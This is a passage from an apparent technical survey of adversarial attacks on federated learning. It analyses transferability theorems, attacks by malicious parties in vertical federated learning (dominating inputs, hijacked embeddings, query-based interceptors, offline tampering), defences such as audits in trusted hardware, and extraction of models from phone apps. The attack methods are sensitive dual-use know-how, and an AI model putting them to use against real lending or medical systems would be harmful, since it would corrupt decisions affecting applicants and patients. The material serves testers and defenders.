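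where $D$ is the difference between the class distributions, $G_j$ the largest gradient of the attacker's model at step $j$, $\mu$ the strength of FedProx's pull towards the global model, and $\gamma$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes with the parameters. Multiplying the right-hand side by $\iota$ bounds the loss gap.

The printed theorem differs from this in two places. Xiong and colleagues write $D$ as the size of $\sum_c (p_V(c) - p_A(c))$, where $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the two clients' data. Each set of shares adds to one, so this sum is always zero. They must mean the L1 distance, $\sum_c |p_V(c) - p_A(c)|$, which they use in their experiments. Their final formula also has a plus sign between the distribution term and the sum over steps, where the derivation has a product. As printed, the bound doesn't depend on the difference between the clients.

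With both corrections the argument works, but the bound quickly becomes too loose to use. For $\eta = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 10$, the growth factor is 1 − 0.001 + 0.1 = 1.099. After 100 local steps, $b^{100}$ is above 12,000. If every gradient has length at most $G$, the bound on the distance between the models is about $1{,}270\,D\,G$.

After 100 local steps, a much simpler argument usually gives a tighter bound. Apart from the pull back towards the start, each step moves a client's model by at most $\eta G$, so after 100 steps each model is at most $G$ from where it began and the two models are at most $2G$ apart. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if $D$ is below about 0.0016, but two clients who each draw 500 CIFAR-10 images at random from the same pool would typically have a $D$ of about 0.15. With ten local steps, the theorem gives the tighter bound whenever $D$ is below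 about 1.26, out of a maximum of 2. The theorem is therefore informative only when local training is short.

The proof also assumes that clients differ only in how many examples of each class they have. Two hospitals with the same share of tumour scans but different scanners would have $D = 0$, and the theorem would imply that their models are identical. The proof does not cover clients who left earlier, although Xiong and colleagues include them among their attackers. A former client's model started from an older global model, and the bound multiplies that initial difference by $b^m$.

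### A small gap is not a successful attack

The definition also causes a problem because the loss gap can be small when an attack fails to transfer and large when it succeeds. An unaltered image that both models classify correctly has a tiny gap, but it fools neither of them. With two classes, suppose an adversarial example has a loss of 0.8 on the attacker's model and 0.6 on the victim's. The gap is only 0.2, but the example fools only the attacker's model. Another example has losses of 9 and 3. The gap is 6, but the attack succeeds because the victim's model gives the correct label a probability of only 5%.

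Together, the attacker's own loss and a limit on the gap can show that an attack will work on the victim's model. With ten classes, a loss above $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the correct label then has a probability below one tenth and some other label must have more. If the attacker's loss is 8 and the gap can't exceed 5, the victim's loss is at least 3 and the attack must succeed. Attackers therefore have another reason to keep raising the loss after they have fooled their own model.

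### What happened in the FedProx experiments

Xiong and colleagues tested the relationship on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with 10 or 100 clients and two image networks, VGG11 and WideResNet-28-10. As the distance between two models' parameters grew, the attack success rate fell sharply. The loss gap grew with the L1 distance between class distributions, with Spearman correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.)

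A correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 is moderate. Squaring it suggests that differences in class distribution account for roughly 16% to 25% of the variation in the ranking of loss gaps. Xiong and colleagues report p-values near zero, but a hundred models yield 4,950 pairs, and pairs that share a model aren't independent. The correlation is also with the loss gap rather than with successful attacks.

Judging by the accuracies under attack, heterogeneity offers little protection. The table shows the accuracy of undefended FedProx models on ordinary images. Under all four attacks, every model's accuracy fell below 1%.

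| Dataset and network | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 94.5% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 88.7% | 75.6% |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 96.5% | 92.5% |

Xiong and colleagues write that the attacks tend to be slightly less effective on non-IID data, but results reported only as "below 1%" can't show such a difference. It is also unclear how the average accuracy could be so low if attack success fell sharply with parameter distance, unless few pairs of models were far apart. That may well have been the case, since local training lasted only one to three passes over the data after each broadcast.

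Federated adversarial training, which Xiong and colleagues use as a baseline for their own defence, produced models that were more vulnerable when the data was non-IID. Under one attack, an iterative method similar to PGD, VGG11 had 84% accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 and 49% on the non-IID version. Without an attack, accuracy differed by only seven points. Uneven data may have made adversarial training less effective, which would outweigh any benefit from less similar models.

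### Dispersion, heterogeneity and averaging

Li and colleagues measured how often adversarial inputs made on a centrally trained surrogate transferred to a federated model. They varied the number of clients sharing the dataset, the mix of classes at each client, how similar the clients' datasets were in size, and the number of clients whose updates the server averaged in each round. The table gives each factor's Spearman correlation with the transfer rate, so a negative value means that transfer fell as the factor increased.

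| Change to the target's training | ResNet50 | Small CNN |
|---|---|---|
| More clients sharing the same data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| More similar class mixes (higher Dirichlet $\alpha$) | 0.59 | 0.07, not significant |
| More uneven dataset sizes | −0.44 | 0.05, not significant |
| More classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| More classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| More clients averaged, surrogate with all the data | −0.79 | −0.83 |
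| More clients averaged, surrogate with 30 clients' data | −0.71 | −0.77 |

Attacks transferred less when the data were more dispersed, when each client had data from fewer classes, and when the server averaged models from more clients. The evidence on heterogeneity is less consistent for the small CNN, where two of the four tests detected no effect.

Kim and colleagues report a related result for attacks by insiders under FedEM. When they made the clients' data more alike, undefended models became easier to attack, but models trained with FedEM plus adversarial training became more robust.

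The correlations that Li and colleagues report apply to an attacker whose surrogate was trained centrally. Anything that makes federated training less like central training should therefore reduce transfer, even if the target is no harder to fool in general. Li and colleagues note that an attacker can remove much of this difference by simulating a federation. Repeating the heterogeneity experiments with a federated surrogate would show how much of the protection remains.

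The result found with averaging also held for other ways of combining updates, including Krum. This makes the cause less clear, because basic Krum picks one client's update and discards the rest. The number of participating clients may affect transfer through something other than averaging, such as which updates are kept or how quickly the model learns. The effect is also limited, since more than a third of the inputs still transferred in each of the main averaging experiments even with all 100 clients in every round.

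### Testing the theorems behind these findings

Li and colleagues support their experiments with two theorems. One gives a lower bound on the expected cosine between the gradients of a central surrogate and a federated target. Its main part has the form

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta] \ge \frac{\text{a term that grows with } T}{4\kappa(B + C) + \text{a term for the starting point}}, \qquad C = \frac{4E^2G^2}{K}$$

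$T$ is the total number of training steps, $E$ the number of local steps per round, $K$ the number of clients whose models the server averages, and $G$ a limit on the size of the gradients. The constant $\kappa$ describes the shape of the loss, and $B$ grows with $E$ and the heterogeneity of the data.

Li and colleagues argue that federated training and heterogeneous data make the denominator larger and the lower bound smaller, but a smaller lower bound doesn't prove their conclusion that attacks transfer less. A cosine that is at least 0.2 may be 0.9, while one that is at least 0.5 may be 0.6. To show that transfer is lower, a theorem would need an upper bound for the federated model that is below a lower bound for the central one.

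The bound also changes in the wrong direction when the server averages more clients. $K$ is in the denominator of $C$, so a larger $K$ makes $C$ smaller and the whole bound larger. Li and colleagues' ResNet50 experiments used 50 local steps (five passes over 500 images in batches of 50). Counting only the terms in $G^2$, $B + C$ then falls from about 29,200 $G^2$ with one client to 19,300 $G^2$ with 100, which raises the bound by up to half. By the reasoning they apply to heterogeneity, averaging more clients should increase transfer, but transfer decreased in their experiments.

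Finally, the bound on the cosine grows without limit as training continues, although a cosine can't exceed 1. The error is in the proof, which claims that the difference in loss between the federated model and the central optimum is at least the product of the lengths of their parameter vectors. If the two models are identical, the difference is zero but the product isn't. The theorem also assumes a simple model with a single best solution, and ResNet50 is not such a model, so correcting the proof would still leave a large gap between the theory and the experiments.

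The second theorem is about averaging. If $n$ models train independently and an operator averages their predictions, the expected squared error on adversarial inputs is a fixed part plus a variance that shrinks as $1/n$:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

This standard result is about averaging predictions, but FedAvg averages parameters. Suppose a model computes $f(x) = a\,b\,x$, and one client has $a = b = 1$ while another has $a = b = -1$. Both clients predict $x$, so their average prediction is also $x$, but averaging their parameters gives $a = b = 0$, which predicts zero for every input. FedAvg prevents such extreme cases by starting all clients from the same parameters in each round, but the shared start also means that their models lack the independence the theorem requires.

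The fixed part may be what matters even for averaged predictions. Adversarial examples that transfer well tend to cause many models to make the same mistake, and averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake. The experiments are still useful evidence that attacks transfer less well as more clients take part in each round, but neither theorem explains why.

### Predictors that a tester can use

The first-order prediction is the most practical way to compare clients' personalised models. It needs one gradient per model and input, and comparing all pairs then takes only simple arithmetic. The tester should calculate the surviving share in the norm that the attack uses and multiply it by the size of the victim's gradient in the matching norm, which is the Euclidean length for an $\ell_2$ budget and the sum of absolute values for a max-norm budget.

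The distance to the victim's decision boundary along the attacker's direction shows the budget at which the attack begins to work. Measuring this distance requires only the victim's predictions, so it is useful when a defence has made the gradients unreliable. It takes more computation than computing the cosine, because the tester must query the victim at many points along the line.

A server that already receives clients' models can easily compute the distance between their parameters, but this distance is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer unless the models recently shared a starting point. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next moves the parameters a long way without changing any prediction. Attacks built on the federated ResNet50 surrogate that Li and colleagues trained also fooled the target model almost every time without using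 its parameters.

Class distributions are the weakest of these predictors. If clients share their class counts, an operator can use them to choose which pairs of clients to test first, but the measured correlations are too low to justify skipping a test. The effect of the number of clients averaged per round is unknown for a new system, so that number is a setting to vary in an experiment.

Any of these predictors needs checking against real attacks. With 40 personalised models, a tester could calculate the first-order prediction for all 1,560 ordered pairs, run PGD on about 50 pairs spread across the range of predictions, and compare the predicted and measured rankings of those 50. If the rankings agree, the tester can concentrate on the pairs with the highest predictions. If they don't, the perturbation budget is probably too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate, and the tester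 will have to run the attack on more pairs.

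## Attacks when several parties contribute to each prediction

In vertical federated learning, a malicious party does not have a complete copy of the model to run PGD on. But unlike a spammer with a copy of the filter, it contributes directly to predictions that the other parties rely on.

### How a joint prediction works

Suppose a bank uses such a system to decide on loans. The bank knows each applicant's income and repayment history, and a financial company knows the same people's investments. Each party runs its features through its own network, called a bottom model, which turns them into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both send their embeddings to a server, where a top model combines them into a probability for each possible answer. With $M$ parties, this is

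$$h_m = f_m(x_m), \qquad p = f_0(h_1, \dots, h_M)$$

where $x_m$ are the features of party $m$, $f_m$ is its bottom model, $h_m$ its embedding, $f_0$ the top model and $p$ the list of probabilities.

The raw features stay with their owners, so the server can't check whether an embedding came from real data. Without touching the bank's data, the financial company can alter an applicant's investment data before computing the embedding, or send numbers that don't correspond to any features.

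The simplest case is logistic regression, where each party contributes a single score and the scores add up to the logarithm of the odds of approval. Suppose the bank's score for an applicant is −2 and the company's honest score is 1. The sum is −1, which gives a 27% probability of approval, so the bank refuses the loan. If the company sends 2.5 instead, the sum is 0.5, the probability rises to 62% and the bank approves the loan.

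### Inputs that outweigh the other parties

A score of 2.5 would give an applicant whose score at the bank is −4 only an 18% probability of approval. If the bank's scores range from −5 to 5, a score of 10 would give every applicant a probability above 99%, regardless of the bank's data about them.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, call this an adversarial dominating input. Formally, an input $x_A^*$ from party A dominates if the joint output $f$ hardly varies with the other parties' inputs $x_B$:

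$$\mathrm{Var}_{x_B}\big(f(x_A^*, x_B)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a small number. In practice, they count an input as dominating if the system gives the attacker's chosen label for at least 95% of the other parties' test inputs, or 99% in a stricter version. An ordinary adversarial example only has to change the prediction for one particular bank record.

Besides controlling the result, the attacker may earn more money, because some systems pay each party according to how much its data mattered to a prediction. A dominating input makes the other parties' data seem to matter very little, so the attacker collects most of the payment.

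Pang and colleagues also prove that dominating inputs exist in vertical logistic regression and in split neural networks, the two designs behind most such systems. In logistic regression, they exist because a large enough score pushes every probability close to 100%. The proof can't apply to every trained model, though, because a party whose features have zero weight can't influence the prediction.

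To find a dominating input, the company needs some joint predictions for people whose bank records it knows. Pang and colleagues suggest that it recruits a few accomplices, who become customers of both firms and disclose their bank data to the company. The company then repeats three steps:

1. It requests a joint prediction for an accomplice's record and for a slightly changed version of that record.
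2. From the difference, it estimates how strongly the bank's data affect the output, which the researchers call the saliency score.
3. It adjusts its own features to lower a weighted sum of the saliency score and the loss for the label it wants.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits split between the parties, 20 images were enough to build inputs that dominated 95% of the other party's test images. The attack turned more than 33.9% of the attacker's inputs into dominating ones. The researchers compared this with a universal perturbation, a single change designed to make a model misclassify many different images. It fooled the model on about 90% of images, but none of the resulting inputs dominated at the 95% level. This comparison favours the new attack, since universal perturbations are usually designed to cause any wrong label, while dominating inputs have to produce the same label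 every time.

The accomplices may be hard to arrange, even though the attack needs only a few. The company can prepare their records in advance, but the algorithm needs new joint predictions each time the company changes its own features, so the same 20 people would keep appearing in the bank's logs. Pang and colleagues also report success when the attacker knows only the range of the other party's inputs, which would remove the need for accomplices.

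A careful attacker also has to keep its own features realistic. In one version of the attack, no feature may change by more than its variance in normal data. This limit depends on the feature's units, because variance is in squared units. A feature with a standard deviation of 10 could change by 100, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 could change by only 0.01. A tester should instead set the limit as a multiple of the standard deviation, and check that related features remain consistent.

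Operators can search for dominating inputs themselves. Pang and colleagues built a fuzz tester, a program that repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps those that come closer to causing a failure. The honest parties help by sharing their saliency scores, which reveal much less than their data would. In 92 hours, the tester found 2,320 dominating inputs across three kinds of system. Many may be close variants of one another, so the count is better evidence that such inputs are easy to find than of how many separate weaknesses exist.

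### Embeddings found by queries

A party can change its embedding directly rather than through its features. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, tested two ways to do this for an attacker that trains honestly and sees the class probabilities of each joint prediction.

In the replay attack, the financial company stores its embedding for a customer whom the system approved with high confidence. When an unqualified applicant pays for its help, the company sends the stored embedding in place of the applicant's own. The stored embedding comes from a real customer, so a check for implausible values would not flag it.

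The generation attack builds a stronger embedding by trial. The attacker wants the probability of its target class $t$ to exceed all the others, so it lowers the loss

$$\ell(v) = \max_{i \ne t} p_i(v) - p_t(v)$$

where $v$ is the embedding it sends. It starts with zeros and picks one of the embedding's 16 numbers at random. It then estimates the gradient for that number with two queries, as in score-based attacks on whole models, and moves the number accordingly. The attack ran for 300 such steps, or 600 queries, which adjusts each number about 19 times.

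People can often apply for a loan only once in a given period, so the attacker can't run hundreds of queries on the target application. Qiu and colleagues therefore have the attacker prepare the embedding in advance, using other people whom the system confidently places in the original class, such as "refuse". The finished embedding should work on a new applicant from that class at the first attempt. The attack has no perturbation budget, so the embedding can differ greatly from an honest one.

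Success depended heavily on how many features the attacker held. On three two-class tasks (predicting bankruptcies, predicting clicks on advertisements and classifying film reviews), the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time when the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker needed more than half of each image for considerable success. With exactly half, the attack succeeded nearly 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of facial expressions, it reached 99% success only when the attacker held 90% of each image.

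Qiu and colleagues suggest that a column in a table is useful by itself, while half a picture may not contain a complete object. The number of classes could also contribute, since all three easy tasks had two classes and MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten. A tester could separate these explanations by splitting images between parties in a two-class task.

### What poisoning adds

Qiu and colleagues also report a success rate close to 90% with only 10% of the features, but for a different attack in which the attacker also interferes with training. The attacker adds a fixed pattern of random noise to its embeddings for 1% of the examples in the target class, so that the top model learns to associate the pattern with that class. After training, the generation attack starts from this pattern instead of from zeros.

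On CIFAR-10, when the attacker held half of each image, the poisoning raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90% and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%. The noise pattern alone usually had little effect. A third version doesn't need to see any joint probabilities because it trains a surrogate top model on a few known labels, but it also poisons the training. Neither this version nor the higher success rates apply to an attacker that leaves training alone.

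Two further experiments are harder to classify because Qiu and colleagues do not state whether they poisoned the training. In one, the attacker kept 10% of the features while the researchers divided the rest among more and more parties. The attack became more successful, perhaps because no single honest party then had enough influence to outweigh it. Adding parties therefore does not by itself protect against the attack.

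The other experiment tried all 90 pairs of original and target class on CIFAR-10, with 30% of each image. The success rate averaged 21%, and ranged from 0.01% for turning a horse into a car to 87% for turning a horse into a deer. The main CIFAR-10 tests all turned aeroplanes into cars, which had a success rate of 57% in this experiment. Only nine pairs did better, so the main results probably overstate how well the attack works on a typical pair.

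### An interceptor that chooses its targets

An attacker can also be an outsider rather than one of the parties. In *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) study an outsider who can read and change messages between clients and the server, but only on a few connections at once. This attacker has no training data and does not know the top or bottom models. Encrypted connections that also verify the sender would stop the attacker, unless it has broken into the clients' computers.

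The attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the intercepted embeddings. Each number can change by at most a share $\beta$ of the embeddings' range, the gap between their smallest and largest numbers. If the numbers run from −1 to 1 and $\beta = 0.3$, each can change by at most 0.6. The limit is meant to get the attack past a detector that looks only for unusually large values.

Estimating the gradient one number at a time would take too many queries here. In the experiment on film reviews, each client's embedding has 512 numbers, so an attacker on two connections would need 2,048 queries to estimate the full gradient once, and the system allows only 2,000 per input.

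Yao and colleagues therefore change all the numbers at once, in random directions. The attacker draws $n$ random probes $\delta_j$ from a normal distribution, submits the embedding with each probe added, and computes

$$\nabla L(\eta) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j\, L(\eta + \sigma\delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the probes. Probes that raise the loss a lot get a large weight in the sum, so the result points roughly uphill. The attacker then takes a step downhill, returns to within the budget and repeats.

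The probes come in opposite pairs, which makes the estimate less noisy because whatever the two losses in a pair have in common cancels out. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the loss is 2.3 after adding a probe and 1.8 after subtracting it. The pair contributes $(2.3 - 1.8)/(2 \times 0.1) = 2.5$ times the probe's direction. If the attacker uses 100 probes per estimate, the limit of 2,000 queries allows about 20 steps.

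### Finding the best connections

The interceptor also has to decide which connections to attack. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, seven clients each hold one strip of every picture, and the attacker can corrupt two of the clients. That gives 21 possible pairs, some much more useful to the attacker than others.

Yao and colleagues treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each option is a pair of clients, and its reward is the share of inputs in a batch on which the attack fools the model. The attacker has to balance using the pair that has worked best so far against trying others that might work better.

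A standard solution is Thompson sampling. For each pair, the attacker records the average success rate and the number of attempts. Before each round, it draws a random number for each pair from a bell curve centred on that average and attacks the pair with the highest draw. Each pair's curve starts wide and narrows every time that pair is attacked, so a pair with few attempts can still be chosen.

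Yao and colleagues add a rule that drops pairs of clients unlikely to be the best. For example, if the leading pair averages 70% and another pair's best results so far are only around 55%, the attacker stops considering the weaker pair. The rule takes effect after a warm-up period, 80 rounds on FashionMNIST, because dropping pairs too early can eliminate the best one. In one run, the attacker first favoured an inferior pair, but after 140 rounds consistently chose clients 1 and 7. If the clients hold the strips in order, these two hold the outer edges of the picture.

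The researchers prove that the attacker makes only a limited number of attempts on hopeless pairs, however long the attack lasts, whereas under plain Thompson sampling that number can keep growing slowly. The proof assumes that the attacker tries every option at least twice during the warm-up. That is realistic for 21 pairs, but with 28 clients and three corrupted there are 3,276 options, so the warm-up would take at least 6,552 rounds. The method still outperformed plain Thompson sampling in an experiment of that size.

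The attack succeeded on 38% to 99% of inputs when it had to produce a chosen label, and on 41% to 99% when any change of label counted. These results cover six datasets, including credit records, images and text, with six to ten clients. Success generally rose with more corrupted clients and more queries, but on FashionMNIST, raising the budget above 0.3 made hardly any difference.

The attack can use up to 2,000 queries per input. A FashionMNIST round has 128 inputs, so the 80 warm-up rounds alone could take up to 20.5 million queries, though the real number is lower because the attacker stops querying an input once the attack on it succeeds. Yao and colleagues explain that such systems accept repeated queries in case messages get lost, but a bank is unlikely to need 2,000 attempts to process one loan. A limit of five queries per input would give the attacker almost no information for estimating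 a gradient.

### Tampering without queries

Query limits don't stop an attacker that prepares everything offline. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, VeFIT, by a party that supplies features but has no labels. In the loan example, that party is the financial company.

During training, the company follows the rules, but it receives gradients from the bank and can use them to infer some of the labels. It then trains a surrogate top model that predicts these labels from its own embeddings. With the surrogate, it computes two fixed changes, one to add to the features of every applicant and one to its bottom model. Both changes together minimise

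$$\lambda_1 \lVert \hat h - h \rVert_2 - \lambda_2 \log\big(1 - p_s(y \mid \hat h)\big)$$

where $h$ is the honest embedding, $\hat h$ the altered one, $p_s(y \mid \hat h)$ the surrogate's probability for the correct label, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term keeps the altered embedding close to the honest one, and the second makes the correct label unlikely. Since the same changes work for all applicants, the attack takes no extra time once the system is in use.

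Huang and colleagues tested it with two parties, letting the attacker tamper with every prediction.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 75.0% | 54.2% | 20.8 |
| Credit card fraud | 98.0% | 48.6% | 49.3 |
| Medical images | 97.3% | 61.7% | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.0% | 34.7% | 32.3 |

The average drop is 34.5 percentage points. If the attacker tampers with only one prediction in ten, overall accuracy falls by roughly a tenth of that. The experiment also gave the attacker 10% of the training labels, ten times the share that Qiu and colleagues allowed their attacker. The number of labels a real party could infer from its gradients would depend on the system.

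A party could also lower the accuracy without a surrogate, by sending random embeddings or embeddings that belong to other customers. The table doesn't separate this effect from the surrogate's. A tester should measure the drop without a surrogate first, because only the additional drop is due to the surrogate.

The attack is hard to detect, however. Huang and colleagues tested three detectors designed for poisoning on a mix of half honest and half tampered embeddings. On average, the detectors caught 29% of the tampered embeddings, and 53% of their alarms were correct. These two figures imply that they also flagged about 26% of the honest embeddings, so they could barely tell the two apart.

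### Defences in the top model

The simplest defence is to limit the size of each party's embedding, so that no party can control the prediction by sending huge numbers. Qiu and colleagues tested a form of this, called normalisation, against the version of their attack that includes poisoning. On the bankruptcy data, the success rate of an attacker with 10% of the features fell from over 99% to 30%. On MNIST, the rate for an attacker with 30% of each image fell from 85% to zero. But attackers with more than half of the features still succeeded.

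Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the top model's units, is meant to stop the model from relying on a few strong signals. Qiu and colleagues found that it had little effect on the bankruptcy and advertising data. On the image datasets, it nearly stopped the generation attack, but the model's ordinary accuracy also fell rapidly as they switched off more units. The lower success rate is not really a defence, because a model that does its task badly is also worse at producing the label the attacker wants.

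Yao and colleagues tested dropout too, along with two methods that process the embeddings. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to all the embeddings 100 times and takes a majority vote over the resulting predictions. Manifold projection passes the embeddings through an autoencoder, a network that has learned to compress and rebuild honest embeddings. The autoencoder is meant to rebuild an altered embedding as something closer to an honest one.

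On FashionMNIST, all three defences reduced the success of targeted attacks at a budget of 0.3. Against untargeted attacks at a budget of 0.1, smoothing and dropout made only a marginal difference, while manifold projection reduced success by 35–72%. Manifold projection was the strongest of the three but did not stop every attack.

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no change below a certain length will alter the vote, but that length is too short to be of much use here. Even if all 100 votes agree, the guarantee only covers changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, at the usual 99.9% confidence. An attack that changes 1,024 numbers by 0.3 each has a length of 9.6. Covering it would take noise with a standard deviation of 6.4, which would obscure embeddings whose numbers run from 0 to 1.

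The attacks by Yao and colleagues measure the loss through the defended system, so they partly adapt to a defence even when the attacker doesn't know what it is. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder could also train a similar one on the many honest embeddings it already has, then look for changes that survive it. VeFIT already keeps its embeddings close to honest ones, so manifold projection may not stop it and would need to be tested against it.

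Adversarial training is another option, but Qiu and colleagues note that all the parties would have to take part, including the malicious one.

### Auditing a sample of the predictions

Huang and colleagues propose an audit called VeFIA. The bank has some of the company's computation repeated and compares the results, rather than judging whether an embedding looks suspicious. Because the bank isn't allowed to see the company's data, the second computation runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor in the company's own computer that the company can't read or alter.

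The audit works as follows:

1. Before training, the trusted environment stores a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the company's data.
2. After training, the bank checks the model's accuracy on validation data, and the trusted environment stores a fingerprint of the approved model.
3. For each batch of predictions, the bank secretly picks a random sample for checking. The company doesn't know which ones.
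4. The trusted environment confirms that the data and model match their fingerprints. It then runs the first layers of the bottom model and sends the result to a coordinator, which runs the remaining layers.
5. The bank compares the outcome with what the company sent.

The trusted environment is slow, so the bank checks only as many predictions as it can without delaying the rest. If the company tampers with a share $K$ of $N$ predictions and the bank checks a share $W$, the chance of catching at least one is

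$$1 - \binom{N - KN}{WN} \Big/ \binom{N}{WN}$$

The fraction is the chance that a random sample misses every tampered prediction. The next table gives the share of predictions that the bank could check without delay and the share that the company would have to tamper with for a 99.99% chance of detection. The last column applies the same formula to a company that tampers with just ten predictions.

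| Dataset | Predictions | Share checked | Tampered share for 99.99% detection, formula | Same, measured | Chance of catching ten tampered predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 98.5% |
| Credit card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 0.011% | 0.010% | 99.4% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 16.2% | 11.2% | 3% |

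Huang and colleagues report an average measured threshold of 5.4%. This combines results for small networks for tables and larger ones for images, which differ enormously, and the image networks are much slower to check. The formula, which should be exact for a random sample, gives an average of 7%. At the measured CIFAR-10 threshold of 11.2%, it gives a detection rate of about 99.8% rather than 99.99%. Telling those two rates apart takes thousands of repetitions, so the formula is the safer guide.

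The audit is good at catching a party that tampers with many predictions, as VeFIT must to ruin a model's accuracy. It is less suited to catching the corrupt loan service that Qiu and colleagues describe. In the CIFAR-10 system, a party could tamper with about 200 of the 15,000 predictions and still have an even chance of escaping detection. A bank could improve its odds of catching tampering by checking the decisions that matter most, such as large loans it is about to approve, instead of a random sample.

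Among the samples it checked, the audit found every tampered prediction and raised no false alarms. Rounding could affect the comparison, since a graphics card and a trusted environment may calculate slightly different numbers from the same data, but it caused no errors in the tests. Splitting the bottom model with the coordinator could also reveal something about the company's data. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk with an extra term in training, which lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

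The guarantee depends on the trusted environment withstanding attacks by the company that owns the computer, and on the coordinator not working with that company. Huang and colleagues suggest using several independent coordinators in future, so that one honest coordinator would be enough to expose a false result.

The fingerprints also don't cover new data. They prove that a record hasn't changed since before training, but many loan applicants will have joined the company or made new investments since then. The trusted environment could fingerprint new records as they arrive, but this wouldn't show that they were true. A company that enters false investments from the start would pass the audit.

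An interceptor like the one Yao and colleagues studied should also trigger an alarm, because the embedding that arrives would no longer match the trusted result. The bank might then blame an honest company. Signed messages would let the bank check whether the embedding was changed in transit.

### Combining the answers of complete models

Some systems combine whole predictions instead of embeddings. For example, five hospitals might each run a complete model on the same scan and send their predictions to a server. The way the server combines these predictions limits what one dishonest hospital can do.

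Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the server averages the probabilities from five hospitals, one of them dishonest. If the four honest hospitals each give the correct diagnosis 70% and the dishonest one gives it 0%, the average is 56% and the answer is still correct. If the honest hospitals give it only 60%, the average is 48% and the answer is wrong. Averaging the logarithm of the odds would be much more dangerous, because log-odds have no limit and one hospital could send −1,000. With a majority vote, the dishonest hospital changes the result only if the other four are split two against two.

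Voting offers less protection when the attacker alters the scan itself, because all five models then receive the altered version. If the attack fools each model 40% of the time, independently of the others, it fools at least three of the five 32% of the time. If it fools each one 80% of the time, it fools a majority 94% of the time, so voting is then less robust than a single model. In practice, the models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an attack that fools one model can also fool others. A tester should therefore attack the combined system directly rather than estimate its robustness from the separate models.

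The hospitals can vote because they all answer the same question. In vertical federated learning, the parties' embeddings represent different things, such as income and investments, so their median would have no meaning. Qiu and colleagues compare this to the Byzantine generals problem, in which participants must reach agreement even though some of them lie. If there are only two parties and their embeddings support different predictions, the server can't tell which party is lying.

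The bank in the loan example can at least train a second model on its own features and review by hand any large loan that only the joint model would approve. Some of these will be honest cases in which the company's data revealed a good customer, and the bank joined the system to find such customers. The review would therefore take the bank some time even when nobody is cheating.

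## How far the experiments match deployed systems

The most successful attacks on federated models assume that the attacker can read a copy of the model and that the altered input can still change the prediction when it reaches the victim's copy. Whether these assumptions hold in a deployed system depends on the application.

### Reading the model on a phone

Avent et al. and Lyu et al. expect any malicious client to be able to read the broadcast model. Li et al. object that with an app like Gboard, the client would first have to break into the app.

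Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted Gboard's next-word model from the app, including its parameters. Google trained this model with federated learning, so a phone's owner could read at least one federated model in everyday use. The model turns each typed word into 96 numbers, processes them in a layer of 670 units and scores 9,502 possible next words. Those dimensions imply about 1.4 million parameters, which fit in a file of a few megabytes. Suliman and Leith used the model to study a privacy attack and did not try to make it predict wrongly.

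The model was in the app because Gboard makes its predictions on the phone. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), after training, Google may compress the final model before checking its quality and sending it to Gboard's users.

The dispute about the broadcast therefore matters less than it seems. An attacker who extracts the model from the installed app gets the version in use, which is better than an old copy from training. For an app like this, an outsider who installs it can have the same white-box access as a client without taking part in training. Zhang and colleagues, who note that final models "may be accessed by many more parties after public deployment", apply their strongest privacy guarantees to models that go back to phones.

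### How often extraction succeeds

Most of the evidence on extraction comes from apps that don't use federated learning, but the phone's owner faces the same task of extracting a model from the device. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) analysed 46,753 popular Android apps from the US and Chinese markets. Of the 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption.

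They also tested encrypted models. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so they ran apps on their own phones and searched the memory for the decrypted copy. They chose 82 apps and got the machine-learning feature to run in 29. They extracted the model from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, although the paper reports 66%. Those 18 models appeared in 347 apps.

These figures probably understate what a determined attacker can do. Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and they couldn't test some apps because they lacked a local bank account or phone number, which a customer of the bank would have. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports larger studies with similar results. One extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps, and a tool called DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%).

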